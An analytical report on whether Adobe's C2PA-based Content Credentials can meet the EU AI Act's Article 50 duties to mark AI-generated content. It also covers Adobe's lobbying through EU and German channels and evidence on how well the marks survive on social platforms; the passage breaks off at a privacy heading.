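# Adobe, the Content Authenticity Initiative and the labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

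## What does Article 50 require, and what are Content Credentials?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system or with something an AI system made. Among other things, it requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and it requires visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. It does not specify a technology for the marking. Adobe, the American company behind Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, promotes one called Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, built on an open standard. This raises the questions of whether such records can meet the law's requirements and how far Adobe's campaigning shaped the official answer.

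### Who owes which duty

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning companies or bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Adobe is covered as the provider of Firefly, even though its headquarters are in the United States. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make the content detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as separate elements, so a company that marks its images but provides no way to read the mark has not complied.

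The paragraph exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter its input, as well as systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The limits of "standard editing" matter a good deal to a maker of editing software. In the Commission's examples, red-eye removal, minor cropping and noise reduction are exempt, but inserting or removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning requires a mark.

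Paragraph 4 applies to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. They must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Artistic and satirical works have special disclosure rules. A company that builds a generator and then makes deepfakes with it can have duties as both provider and deployer.

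Online platforms that only carry other people's content are neither providers nor deployers. The European Commission encourages them to preserve the marks, but Article 50 doesn't require them to, so marks that can be stripped out may be lost when a platform processes an upload.

Paragraph 5 adds that people must receive the information clearly, in an accessible form where accessibility law applies, and no later than their first exposure to the content. For a deepfake, that means a plainly visible label. The Commission reads the paragraph more loosely for machine-readable marks, taking the "information" to be the result of a detection check and "first exposure" to be the moment when someone sets out to verify a file. That reading suits systems such as Content Credentials, which show a result only when a viewer asks for it.

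### The four tests for marking

A provider's marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission defines each term. An effective solution detects its own marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content. A reliable solution does so accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system produces. A robust solution keeps working when someone compresses or crops the file or deliberately attacks the mark. An interoperable solution allows detection across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each uses.

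The feasibility limit takes account of the type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider need not adopt a technique that is still experimental or not yet on the market. But the Commission calls feasibility an objective notion, so a company can't use its own small budget as an excuse. Providers also have to keep up as the state of the art advances.

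Article 50 lets providers choose how to mark their content. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques. The Commission accepts one technique or several, as long as the solution as a whole meets the requirements. It adds that providers don't have to record a file's full history, though they may use provenance methods to comply. Content Credentials can therefore hold much more information than the law requires, but this doesn't settle whether they are robust enough on their own.

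Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Dates, and the standing of each text

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generative systems on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to meet paragraph 2. The European Union granted the extension in an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force three days later. Article 111(4) of the amended Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the EU's consolidated text, requires providers of such systems to "take the necessary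 steps in order to comply with Article 50(2)" by the December date. The extension covered only marking. Deepfake labels were due from August, and nobody has to mark material generated before August.

Only the Act is legally binding. The Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of it, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule them. The Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (European Commission, 2026) on 8 May 2026. On 20 July it approved the content of the final version but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026).

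The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the transparency code) is a voluntary guide to complying in practice. One section covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the process began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. The AI Office, the Commission department that ran the process, appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting. A consultation took place that autumn, followed by a first draft on 17 December 2025, a second on 5 March 2026 and the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission issued a positive opinion on the code on 8 July.

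That opinion gives the code most of its practical effect, because the advantages of signing depend on an official finding that the code is adequate. The European Commission says regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. Other companies may comply by different means, but they should then explain how their measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis against the code, and they can expect more requests for information. The code therefore affects even companies that don't sign it, so anyone promoting a marking technology had good reason to care about its contents.

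### Adobe, the CAI and C2PA

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with the New York Times and Twitter in late 2019, according to C2PA. The CAI is a membership and advocacy body. Its *Our members* describes its work as education and free open-source tools that other companies can use to add Content Credentials to their own products. Adobe wrote in a report under the EU's disinformation code that it "leads" the initiative. Adobe Research puts the CAI's membership at over 6,000.

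The standard comes from a different organisation, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, the chip designers Arm and Intel, the BBC, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic launched it in February 2021 (C2PA, 2022). C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, an American non-profit, and it brought together the CAI and Project Origin, a parallel effort by Microsoft and several news organisations. It writes the technical specification, keeps a list of certificate authorities it trusts, and runs a programme that checks whether products follow the rules.

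Adobe employees work on both the CAI and C2PA. Adobe Design's *Behind the design* introduces Pia Blumenthal as head of product design for Adobe's CAI team and co-chair of a C2PA task force on user experience. Rosenthol (2025), an Adobe employee, announced version 2.2 of the C2PA specification to a web-standards mailing list as "our new 2.2 version". The CAI's advocacy can therefore fairly be read as close to Adobe's own. Adobe also has plenty of influence in C2PA, but Microsoft or the BBC may too, so a C2PA position is not necessarily Adobe's. Anyone may implement the standard royalty-free, so any benefit Adobe gets from wide adoption does not come from licence fees.

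### How one image gets its credential

Suppose a designer asks an image generator that supports Content Credentials for a picture of a flooded street in Lisbon. Before the generator outputs the JPEG, it assembles a manifest, the signed bundle that makes up one Content Credential.

It starts with statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard types and requires two of them in every manifest. One is a list of actions. For the Lisbon picture, the list would contain the action "created" and could add the time and the name and version of the software. It can also carry a source-type code, which is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in the generative-AI example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. This field is the important one for Article 50 because it is the machine-readable flag that AI made the image. The manifest can also include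 the designer's prompt as an input.

The other compulsory statement ties the manifest to the file. The software runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short number. Changing even one pixel produces a different number, and finding a second file with the same number is practically impossible. Because the manifest will sit inside the JPEG it describes, the software leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation.

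Next the software writes a claim, which lists all the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. The matching public key comes in a certificate that identifies the signer, here the company behind the generator. The signature protects the picture indirectly, because the signed claim contains a hash of the binding statement, which in turn contains the hash of the picture. The software should also obtain a time-stamp from a trusted outside service, because without one the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

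Some days later a newspaper's picture editor opens the file in a program that can read Content Credentials. The program checks the signature against the public key and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It then recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If all these checks pass, the editor sees that the picture came from an AI generator and whose software signed the record.

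A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the record, or the parts of the file that the hash covers, since signing. With a certificate from the trust list, it also shows who signed. It doesn't prove that the record's statements are true. C2PA says its checks establish only that a record is well-formed, untampered and from a trusted signer. The signer doesn't vouch for every statement in the record either. The specification separates statements the signer makes from those the software gathered, which include information a person typed in, such as the designer's name.

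A missing credential proves even less, because adding one is optional under the standard. A photograph without a credential may be genuine, and an AI image without one may come from a generator that doesn't use them. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media that lack Content Credentials.

Editing a picture invalidates its Content Credentials unless the editing program supports them. If the designer crops the Lisbon picture in a program that doesn't support them, the picture's hash no longer matches and the check fails. A program that does support them writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as part of the picture's history.

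### Watermarks, fingerprints and "durable" credentials

The manifest in this example is metadata attached to a file and digitally signed so that later changes can be detected. C2PA acknowledges that people and programs can remove it altogether. Two other techniques work on the content itself.

An imperceptible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. It might carry only a flag that AI made the content, or an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. Software computes a short description of how the content looks or sounds and searches a database for a match. Unlike the cryptographic hash in the manifest, a fingerprint is designed so that a resized or recompressed copy should still match. This tolerance means that a fingerprint isn't unique, so a match can be wrong.

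Adobe describes Content Credentials as a combination of metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting, which it calls "durable" credentials. In the Lisbon case, the generator would first hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark. It must do this before hashing because a watermark changes pixels. It would then sign and attach the manifest as before, and store a copy of the manifest with the picture's fingerprint in an online repository. If a social network later strips the metadata, a checking program can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint, and use it to fetch the stored copy. C2PA's specification formally defines the term more loosely, counting a credential as durable if either a watermark or a fingerprint allows someone to find it in a repository.

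The recovered record is weaker evidence than the original attachment. Its signature is still valid, so the viewer knows the record is authentic. But the specification warns that its hash will usually not match the viewer's file, and the link between the two then depends on the watermark or fingerprint.

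## What has Adobe asked European policymakers for, and through which channels?

Adobe has said in filings to EU and German bodies that it wants governments and companies to adopt Content Credentials. It has also declared its support for the AI Act's transparency rules. No submission on Article 50 by Adobe, the CAI or C2PA appears to be public, so Adobe's detailed wishes for the transparency code can only be guessed at.

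### Meetings and money in Brussels

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their aims, staff and spending in the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes data from the register, has a copy of Adobe's entry from 26 April 2024, along with 17 meetings that Adobe held with senior people at the Commission from 2015 onwards. (Two of the 17 have the same date, subject and official, so they may be one meeting entered twice.)

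The earliest meetings covered topics such as data protection and open standards. Ten of the 17 entries mention AI, the first in October 2018, about a year before Adobe founded the CAI. In June 2020, Adobe held what the list calls a "technical discussion on disinformation" with the staff of Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. That November, it discussed disinformation and AI with Jourová herself by video.

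Three meetings in 2023 are the most relevant to Article 50, because they took place while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act. On 8 June Adobe discussed the Act with Werner Stengg, from the staff of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. On 25 October it discussed the Act with Stengg again, in a meeting listed under Jourová's office, and discussed AI with Anthony Whelan, from the staff of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The entries show that Adobe had access near the top of the Commission, but their subject lines are only a few words long and don't indicate what Adobe asked for or whether marking came up.

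The Commission released its minutes of the June meeting and one other document about it in response to a request for its records, *Documents related to 08.06.2023 meeting with NOVE and Adobe* (Henning, 2023). The request names the consultancy nove alongside Adobe as a party to the meeting. Any account of the meeting could only bear on the Act itself, because work on the transparency code began more than two years later.

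Rao (2024), Adobe's general counsel, wrote on a blog of the software trade association BSA that the company had been "honored to advise" on several policies, including the AI Act. Rao didn't say what the advice was or whether anyone took it.

In its register entry, Adobe declared "active bilateral engagements on AI Act". It also declared support for amendments on deepfakes connected with INGE, a European Parliament committee on foreign interference. This is the closest the entry comes to a specific request about synthetic media. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Adobe had responded to three EU consultations, on the Commission's AI white paper, the Digital Services Act and the European Democracy Action Plan.

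Adobe put its EU lobbying costs for the year to November 2023 at between €200,000 and €299,999. At least a third of that went to the consultancy Nove, which received between €100,000 and €199,999. Adobe had two lobbying staff of its own, one in Germany and one in France, who each spent about half their time on EU affairs. Two lobbying watchdogs put the digital industry's EU lobbying spending at €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), so Adobe accounted for less than 0.3% of the 2023 total. Adobe's spending also covered many other subjects, including copyright, cybersecurity and electronic signatures, and the entry gives no separate figure for Content Credentials.

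The list of meetings covers only commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general, so it would not include any meetings Adobe had with more junior officials. The April 2024 entry predates the drafting of the transparency code by well over a year, so it can't show what contact Adobe had with the Commission during the drafting.

### The disinformation code and the AI Pact

Adobe has made its most explicit appeals in an EU setting under a different code, the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, which it signed in June 2022. The code, which became a Code of Conduct in January 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments against false information online. Each signatory chooses which commitments to accept and then reports on them.

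Commitment 20 is about giving people tools to check where digital content came from. Its two measures have signatories develop such tools or standards and support organisations that do. Both measures name C2PA as an example. An EU-backed text had therefore named Adobe's preferred standard, without requiring it, before drafting of the transparency code began.

Adobe wrote in its *Report March 2025* (2025) that it was "encouraged" by the inclusion of these commitments and urged all relevant signatories to take them up, an appeal it repeated a year later. The appeal was addressed to other companies, not the Commission, and concerned a voluntary code, so it isn't a request to write C2PA into law. Adobe's satisfaction with the wording also doesn't prove that Adobe supplied it.

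Adobe's longer *Report March 2026* (2026) describes in more detail how the company promotes the standard. Adobe chairs C2PA's Technical Working Group and co-chairs the task force on conformance, which deals with whether products follow the specification. Its communications and policy employees also support C2PA's "external engagement".

Adobe also employs people full-time on provenance work, including a team for "advocacy and education". It isn't clear how much of that work, if any, Adobe counts as lobbying in its register entries, so the declared sums may understate the resources behind the campaign.

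In the same report, Adobe goes further than voluntary adoption and says it wants international standards organisations to adopt C2PA's work as "the leading industry standard" for provenance. Formal recognition would probably help under Article 50, since the law expects marking to be interoperable and regulators can more easily point to an established standard than to one that a single company prefers. This link to Article 50 is an inference that Adobe doesn't make in the report.

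The AI Pact was another channel. Under this Commission scheme, companies voluntarily pledge to prepare for the AI Act before its rules apply, and the AI Office holds webinars and workshops for participants. Adobe announced its commitment in September 2024 and later described this as "reiterating our support for the transparency requirements under the EU AI Act".

Adobe's presence on the list of signatories is good evidence of its general support for the pledges, but weak evidence that it made any particular promise about marking AI content. The pledge text by the EU AI Office (2024) has three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems that might count as high-risk, and promote knowledge of AI among staff. Developers can also choose to commit to making AI content detectable through measures "such as watermarks and metadata identifiers". Signatories promise only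 their best efforts, and the European Commission says the pledges have no legal force. It adds that more than half of the companies took on additional commitments, but its list doesn't show which company chose what.

### The German register

National governments are also worth lobbying because they negotiate EU laws and help enforce them. Germany requires companies that lobby its federal parliament or government to register, and the entry for Adobe's German subsidiary is more direct than anything in the EU register.

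Lobbyregister's *Adobe Systems GmbH* (2026) lists 23 fields of interest for the subsidiary, from school education to competition law, but only one specific regulatory project, implementing Content Credentials as a "nutrition label" for digital content. The subsidiary says it promotes the technology internationally as a response to manipulated media and disinformation. In the year to November 2025 it spent between €90,001 and €100,000 on lobbying, with staffing equivalent to a quarter of one full-time employee. It names one lobbyist, Stefanie Valdés-Scott, and describes talks with federal ministries, the Chancellery and members of the Bundestag.

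This is the best evidence that Adobe lobbies for Content Credentials as well as marketing them. But "implementation" is ambiguous: Adobe might want Germany to require the technology, recommend it, or use it for the government's own publications. The entry doesn't mention Article 50 or the transparency code. As in Brussels, the spending figure covers all of Adobe's lobbying in the country.

Adobe first declared the project on 8 May 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *Implementierung von Content Credentials als "Nährwertkennzeichen" für digitale Inhalte* (2024). By then negotiators had settled the original text of Article 50. Adobe may have begun the work earlier, but any lobbying after the declaration could only have affected how the law was put into practice.

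### The consultations on Article 50

The transparency code offered a more direct opportunity. In the autumn of 2025 the Commission consulted the public, and in November the code's chairs held their first workshops with AI providers, makers of marking tools, industry associations, researchers and civil society. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the marking group discussed interoperability and standards, among other things, and the deepfakes group discussed the potential of provenance and cryptographic verification, the kind of technology Adobe promotes. The chairs invited written submissions for the first draft.

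The Commission published minutes and a participant list. The list could show whether Adobe took part, but not what it asked for.

The European Commission had the drafters collect feedback on the code's second draft until 30 March 2026, through a survey open to the code's participants and observers. A company could therefore have sent detailed comments that the public never saw, so the lack of a published submission from Adobe is not evidence that it submitted nothing.

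Some companies did make their views public, including Google, whose response to the second draft is in the German lobby register. Google complained that the first draft had been too prescriptive and had invented requirements with no basis in the Act. It welcomed many changes in the second but still found provisions it considered disproportionate or without a clear legal basis. A paper like this lets outsiders compare a company's demands with the final text line by line, which they can't do for Adobe. Adobe might have asked the drafters to name C2PA, to accept signed metadata without a watermark, or to require several techniques together. Any of these would fit its general statements.

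In an interview mostly about copyright, Adobe's chief legal officer, Louise Pentland, was also asked about watermarking by a reporter at the company's 2026 conference. According to TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection* (2026), Pentland rejected visible marks as the default, preferring metadata or something like a QR code to preserve the integrity of an artist's work.

The objection is easier to reconcile with the machine-readable marks of Article 50(2) than with the visible labels that paragraph 4 requires on deepfakes. However, Pentland objected to visible marks as a default, which leaves room for exceptions, and the article doesn't connect the remark to Article 50. The remark is a fair guide to Adobe's preferences, but it was not a submission to policymakers.

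### The trade associations' letter

Adobe's trade associations made much more specific demands. On 3 July 2026, after the final code and shortly before the final Guidelines, BSA, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), CCIA Europe and DOT Europe wrote to the Commission about the draft Guidelines. In their letter, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), they accused the Commission of going beyond the Act in several respects.

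The associations' demand most relevant to Content Credentials was that a "single appropriate marking measure" should be enough for lower-risk outputs. They maintained that the code already allowed this, and argued that combining several techniques for such outputs was disproportionate and would raise costs without protecting people much better. They also asked for flexibility on text, because text watermarks are immature and a company that builds on somebody else's model may lack the access needed to add one.

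The associations also wanted the definition of a deepfake to cover only people, places and things that actually exist, and to exclude content made with the depicted person's permission. They asked the Commission to accept "layered" visible disclosure, in which a viewer might see an icon and open a menu for details. They objected to the Commission encouraging deployers to act on marking before providers had the tools ready, and to regulators using a supposedly voluntary code as the standard for everyone.

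Adobe has substantial ties to two of the four groups, BSA and ITI. It reports paying $875,000 a year to BSA and $300,000 to ITI, compared with $75,000 or less to most of the other groups it lists. CCIA Europe and DOT Europe aren't on the list. The BSA payment is well above Adobe's declared EU lobbying budget, but it supports BSA's work around the world and only part of it goes to lobbying. Adobe says it takes an active role in most of its associations, through boards, committees or working groups. Rao was on BSA's board in 2024 and had previously chaired it.

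None of this shows that Adobe endorsed every demand in the letter, because associations often settle on positions that some of their members would not have chosen. Adobe says that its vice-president for public policy vets "external engagement from associations", but that phrase is too vague to establish that anyone at Adobe approved this letter.

There is also some reason to doubt that the one-mark demand was Adobe's own priority. The associations didn't mention Content Credentials, and their proposal would have let a company use a watermark without metadata or metadata without a watermark. A rule requiring several techniques might even suit Adobe, whose "durable" credentials already combine them. The request for layered disclosure looks closer to Adobe's known views, since Pentland dislikes visible marks and Content Credentials show their details when a user asks for them, but this too is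 only a resemblance.

### Public interest and commercial interest

Adobe argues for Content Credentials mainly on public-interest grounds. In its disinformation-code reports, it warns that people who have been fooled once will start to doubt everything they see online, including what is true. Rao made a similar case in 2024, when about four billion people were expected to vote, arguing that a record of a picture's origin would help restore trust.

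The company has backed this argument with free resources. The C2PA standard is open and royalty-free, and the CAI gives away software for implementing it. Adobe (2024) announced a free web app that lets creators attach credentials to their work, and described its goal as the adoption of Content Credentials as "the industry standard". In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the CAI argues that only an open specification could have solved the problem, and denies that its growth was due to regulation.

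But Adobe also has money at stake. As the provider of Firefly, it has to comply with Article 50(2), and compliance is cheaper if regulators accept a technology it has already built into its products. It also sells authenticity services to other companies, so the rules it publicly supports help create demand for those services. Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* introduces tools that attach credentials to marketing material automatically, sign files with a company's own certificate, or embed lasting watermarks. Adobe lists "Compliance with emerging regulations around AI content disclosure" among the things its customers want.

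Competitors can build on the same open standard, which limits this advantage. Adobe is also not the only company making the commercial connection. *Making Generative AI Safer* (Guinard and Rodriguez, 2026), published on the blog of the watermarking company Digimarc, discusses C2PA's role in complying with the AI Act. Guinard is a strategic advisor to C2PA, and Rodriguez is Digimarc's chief technology officer. Adobe does have a head start over many rivals, because it has worked on the specification for years and already includes credentials in Photoshop, Premiere Pro and Lightroom.

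## Can Content Credentials alone satisfy the law?

Adobe's head start is most valuable if a company can comply with Article 50(2) just by attaching Content Credentials to its AI output. For images, audio and video, the signed manifest alone is probably not enough, because it is lost too easily to count as robust. There is a good case that it is effective and a fair case that it is interoperable. Adding a watermark that links to a stored copy of the manifest solves much of the robustness problem. Plain text is a harder case because it has nowhere to carry a manifest.

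### What supporters can point to

Content Credentials work at a basic level, and anyone can read a manifest's AI flag with free software. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and checked them with the CAI's free Verify tool (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The researchers found Content Credentials in 11 files from six of the tools, including Adobe Firefly, Gemini and Grok. Some cameras also support the standard, and the first consumer model was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

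The signature gives Content Credentials an advantage over ordinary metadata, which anyone can rewrite without leaving a trace. Checking the signature also gives a definite result, unlike the statistical result from a watermark detector.

Content Credentials can also show how someone made and edited a picture, while a simple AI flag shows only whether AI was used. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed people six previews of news articles with either no provenance label or a label at one of three levels of detail. The labels made the images seem more transparent and credible and raised trust in the news source. These results support using Content Credentials, but they are weaker evidence of compliance, because the experiment measured impressions and Article 50(2) doesn't require the extra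 detail.

Microsoft made a more legal argument in *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*. The paper has no named author, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's federal digital ministry on 20 October 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). It is therefore evidence of Microsoft's position, not Adobe's.

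Microsoft proposed judging marking technologies by criteria such as security, availability, interoperability across platforms and fit with open metadata standards. It called Content Credentials "a current example of a technical solution that meets these criteria" for audiovisual media and for text in documents such as PDFs. Its list of criteria, which it didn't present as complete, doesn't include whether a mark survives changes to the file. Microsoft wanted providers to choose a technique for each medium, because methods for some media, especially text, were still developing, and it didn't ask the Commission to require C2PA.

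WITNESS, a human rights organisation, also assessed C2PA favourably in *Art. 50*, its answer to the Commission's consultation in autumn 2025. It gave C2PA 5 out of 5 for effectiveness and 4 out of 5 for each of the other three legal tests. But it classed C2PA as a combination of metadata, cryptography, watermarks and fingerprints, so the robustness score doesn't apply to a manifest alone.

### When the metadata disappears

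Suppose the designer from the earlier example posts the AI picture of a flooded Lisbon street on a social network that discards metadata, and a reader takes a screenshot and passes it on. If the generator attached only a manifest, the network removes it during the upload. Even if the network had kept the manifest, the screenshot wouldn't contain it, because a screenshot is a new file made from what was on the screen. Anyone who checks the screenshot will find no credential, just as with most ordinary photographs.

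If the generator also hid a watermark in the picture, a checking program may still be able to read it in the screenshot and fetch the stored manifest. The reader then learns that the picture came from an AI generator and which company signed the manifest. This route can fail in more ways, however, because the watermark has to survive the network's compression and the screenshot, the program has to be able to read that company's watermark, and the repository has to be online.

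Platforms often remove the metadata. Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

That was a single clip, but Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a larger test on 21 September 2026, after Article 50 had begun to apply. They uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube, then checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X.

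The breakdown by tool is encouraging for C2PA. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that started with Content Credentials, and only 8 of the other 21. Some of the 38 also had watermarks, so the credentials may not explain the whole difference. Platforms labelled 4 of the 7 uploads made with Firefly.

A platform can read a credential and label the post but still remove the credential from the file. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could read, including Google's SynthID watermark. TikTok attached new C2PA data recording the labels it had applied, and some of the YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. The researchers used one account and few files, so the percentages are rough. They also didn't use a detector for any Adobe watermark, so the test doesn't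 show whether a "durable" Firefly credential would have survived.

Supporters of C2PA reply that the platforms are at fault and can improve. In autumn 2025, the news site Indicator audited five platforms and found that they had correctly labelled only 169 of 516 posts containing AI images or videos. Andy Parsons, Adobe's senior director for content authenticity, answered that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, and predicted that more would display it in the coming months.

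Some evidence supports this prediction. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Better display by platforms would help people who see the original post, but a screenshot of that post would still lack the manifest.

It also doesn't relieve the provider of its own duty to use a robust mark. A provider that knows how platforms treat metadata would struggle to argue that a manifest alone is robust. The law requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, but this limit does little to help providers of image and video systems, because companies already use watermarks that survive processing on at least some platforms.

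*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating every picture without credentials as suspect would require provenance tools for all content, genuine or synthetic, and platforms that preserve and interpret the data. That is still a long way off. In *C2PA content credentials* (2026), an ongoing check of images by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, only 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest.

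### The argument for layers

Adobe addresses the loss of metadata with "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed manifest. In the debate over the transparency code, some participants objected that marking content in several layers might be infeasible or outside the scope of Article 50. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* responded that Adobe's Content Credentials, Google's SynthID and OpenAI's use of C2PA already combined several layers.

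WITNESS, a member of both of the code's working groups, told the drafters in January 2026 that the first draft's requirement for layered marking was "both feasible and appropriate". It accepted that there might be exceptions where layered marking was impractical or harmful, but didn't want these to undermine the general rule. Its examples show that large companies can combine techniques, but are weaker evidence about the costs for a small provider.

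In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) also favoured combining methods. They concluded that signed provenance and a watermark can together support "high-confidence" checks, in which a program validates claims about a file's origin under defined conditions. They considered fingerprinting unsuitable for such checks and expensive at scale, though useful for manual investigations. On this view, most of the benefit of Adobe's combination comes from the signed manifest and the watermark.

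Article 50 requires providers to make detection possible, but Young and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit a public watermark detector, and they recommend extra safeguards before a company releases one. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. Combining techniques reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Do different checkers give the same answer?

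C2PA has a clear advantage in interoperability because its standard is open. In principle, one program can read manifests from any company, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues had to use Google's and OpenAI's own tools to look for some other signals. This advantage may be shrinking, since images from OpenAI and Runway in their test also carried Google's SynthID.

Companies don't all implement the standard in the same way. IPTC found that OpenAI and Google used different versions of the specification, and that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. WITNESS was concerned that an open standard could still favour large companies, because implementing the specification and getting products through the approval programme takes money and administrative capacity.

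Reliability is more disputed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification and tested existing products. It concluded that C2PA does not meet its own security goals. Approved checking programs sometimes gave different results for the same file, and users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had made it.

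In one of the researchers' examples, someone got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. In another example, a picture from a C2PA trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers also showed that someone could alter time-stamps, and on some files location data, without the programs detecting it.

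Some of these faults matter less for Article 50. A false location has no effect on an AI mark, and an AI provider can't stop a camera from certifying a fake as authentic. The disagreements and expired records are more serious, because a mark hardly seems reliable if two approved programs read it differently or neither can verify it a year later.

C2PA has dealt with some of the criticism. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, three months later, addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues are more positive about version 2.3, because C2PA now enforces security levels for signing certificates, which lets programs that check credentials tell stronger guarantees from weaker ones. They work for a founding member of C2PA, but they call for people to keep trying to break the system. Since many of the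 faults lie in how programs check credentials, C2PA could fix them without abandoning the basic design.

### Text and openly released models

Content Credentials can't mark a paragraph that someone copies from a chatbot into an email. Young and colleagues explain that the standard covers text only inside files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. A provider can instead watermark the text itself by building a statistical pattern into the choice of words, but detection becomes less accurate when the passage is short or someone has reworded it.

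Microsoft therefore asked for short outputs to be exempt, especially those under 30 words, saying that marking tools work much less well on them. That would cover many headlines and social media posts. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the EU rules led Anthropic to add text watermarks. This makes it harder to argue that providers can do nothing about text, though it doesn't show how well the watermarks work. A company that relies on Content Credentials for its images still needs another way to mark its chatbot's text.

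Openly released models create a different problem because software attaches the manifest after the model has produced an image. A company can do this for images made on its own servers, but anyone can download an open model and run it without adding one. Microsoft acknowledged this in its paper and suggested that the people who run such models, or host them for others, would often be better placed to add the manifest.

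WITNESS argued that this would be too late. In its comments on the first draft, it said that providers of open models can fully comply only by building marks in during training, because anyone can generate unmarked content after release. Microsoft's paper contains an objection to this as well. A watermark is easier to remove once the details of the method are public, and Microsoft thought companies should avoid marks that are easy to attack.

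The parties also disagreed over who is responsible. In comments on the second draft, BSA (2026) opposed extending obligations to companies that provide only the model. WITNESS agreed that the legal duty falls on providers of AI systems, but wanted the code to treat marking at the model level as a condition that makes their compliance possible. Recital 133 allows marking at either level but doesn't require it at the model level, so BSA has a good point about the law. I think WITNESS has the better practical argument, because users can choose not to attach a manifest, whereas a built-in watermark doesn't depend on their cooperation, even if some of them manage to defeat it.

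### Privacy

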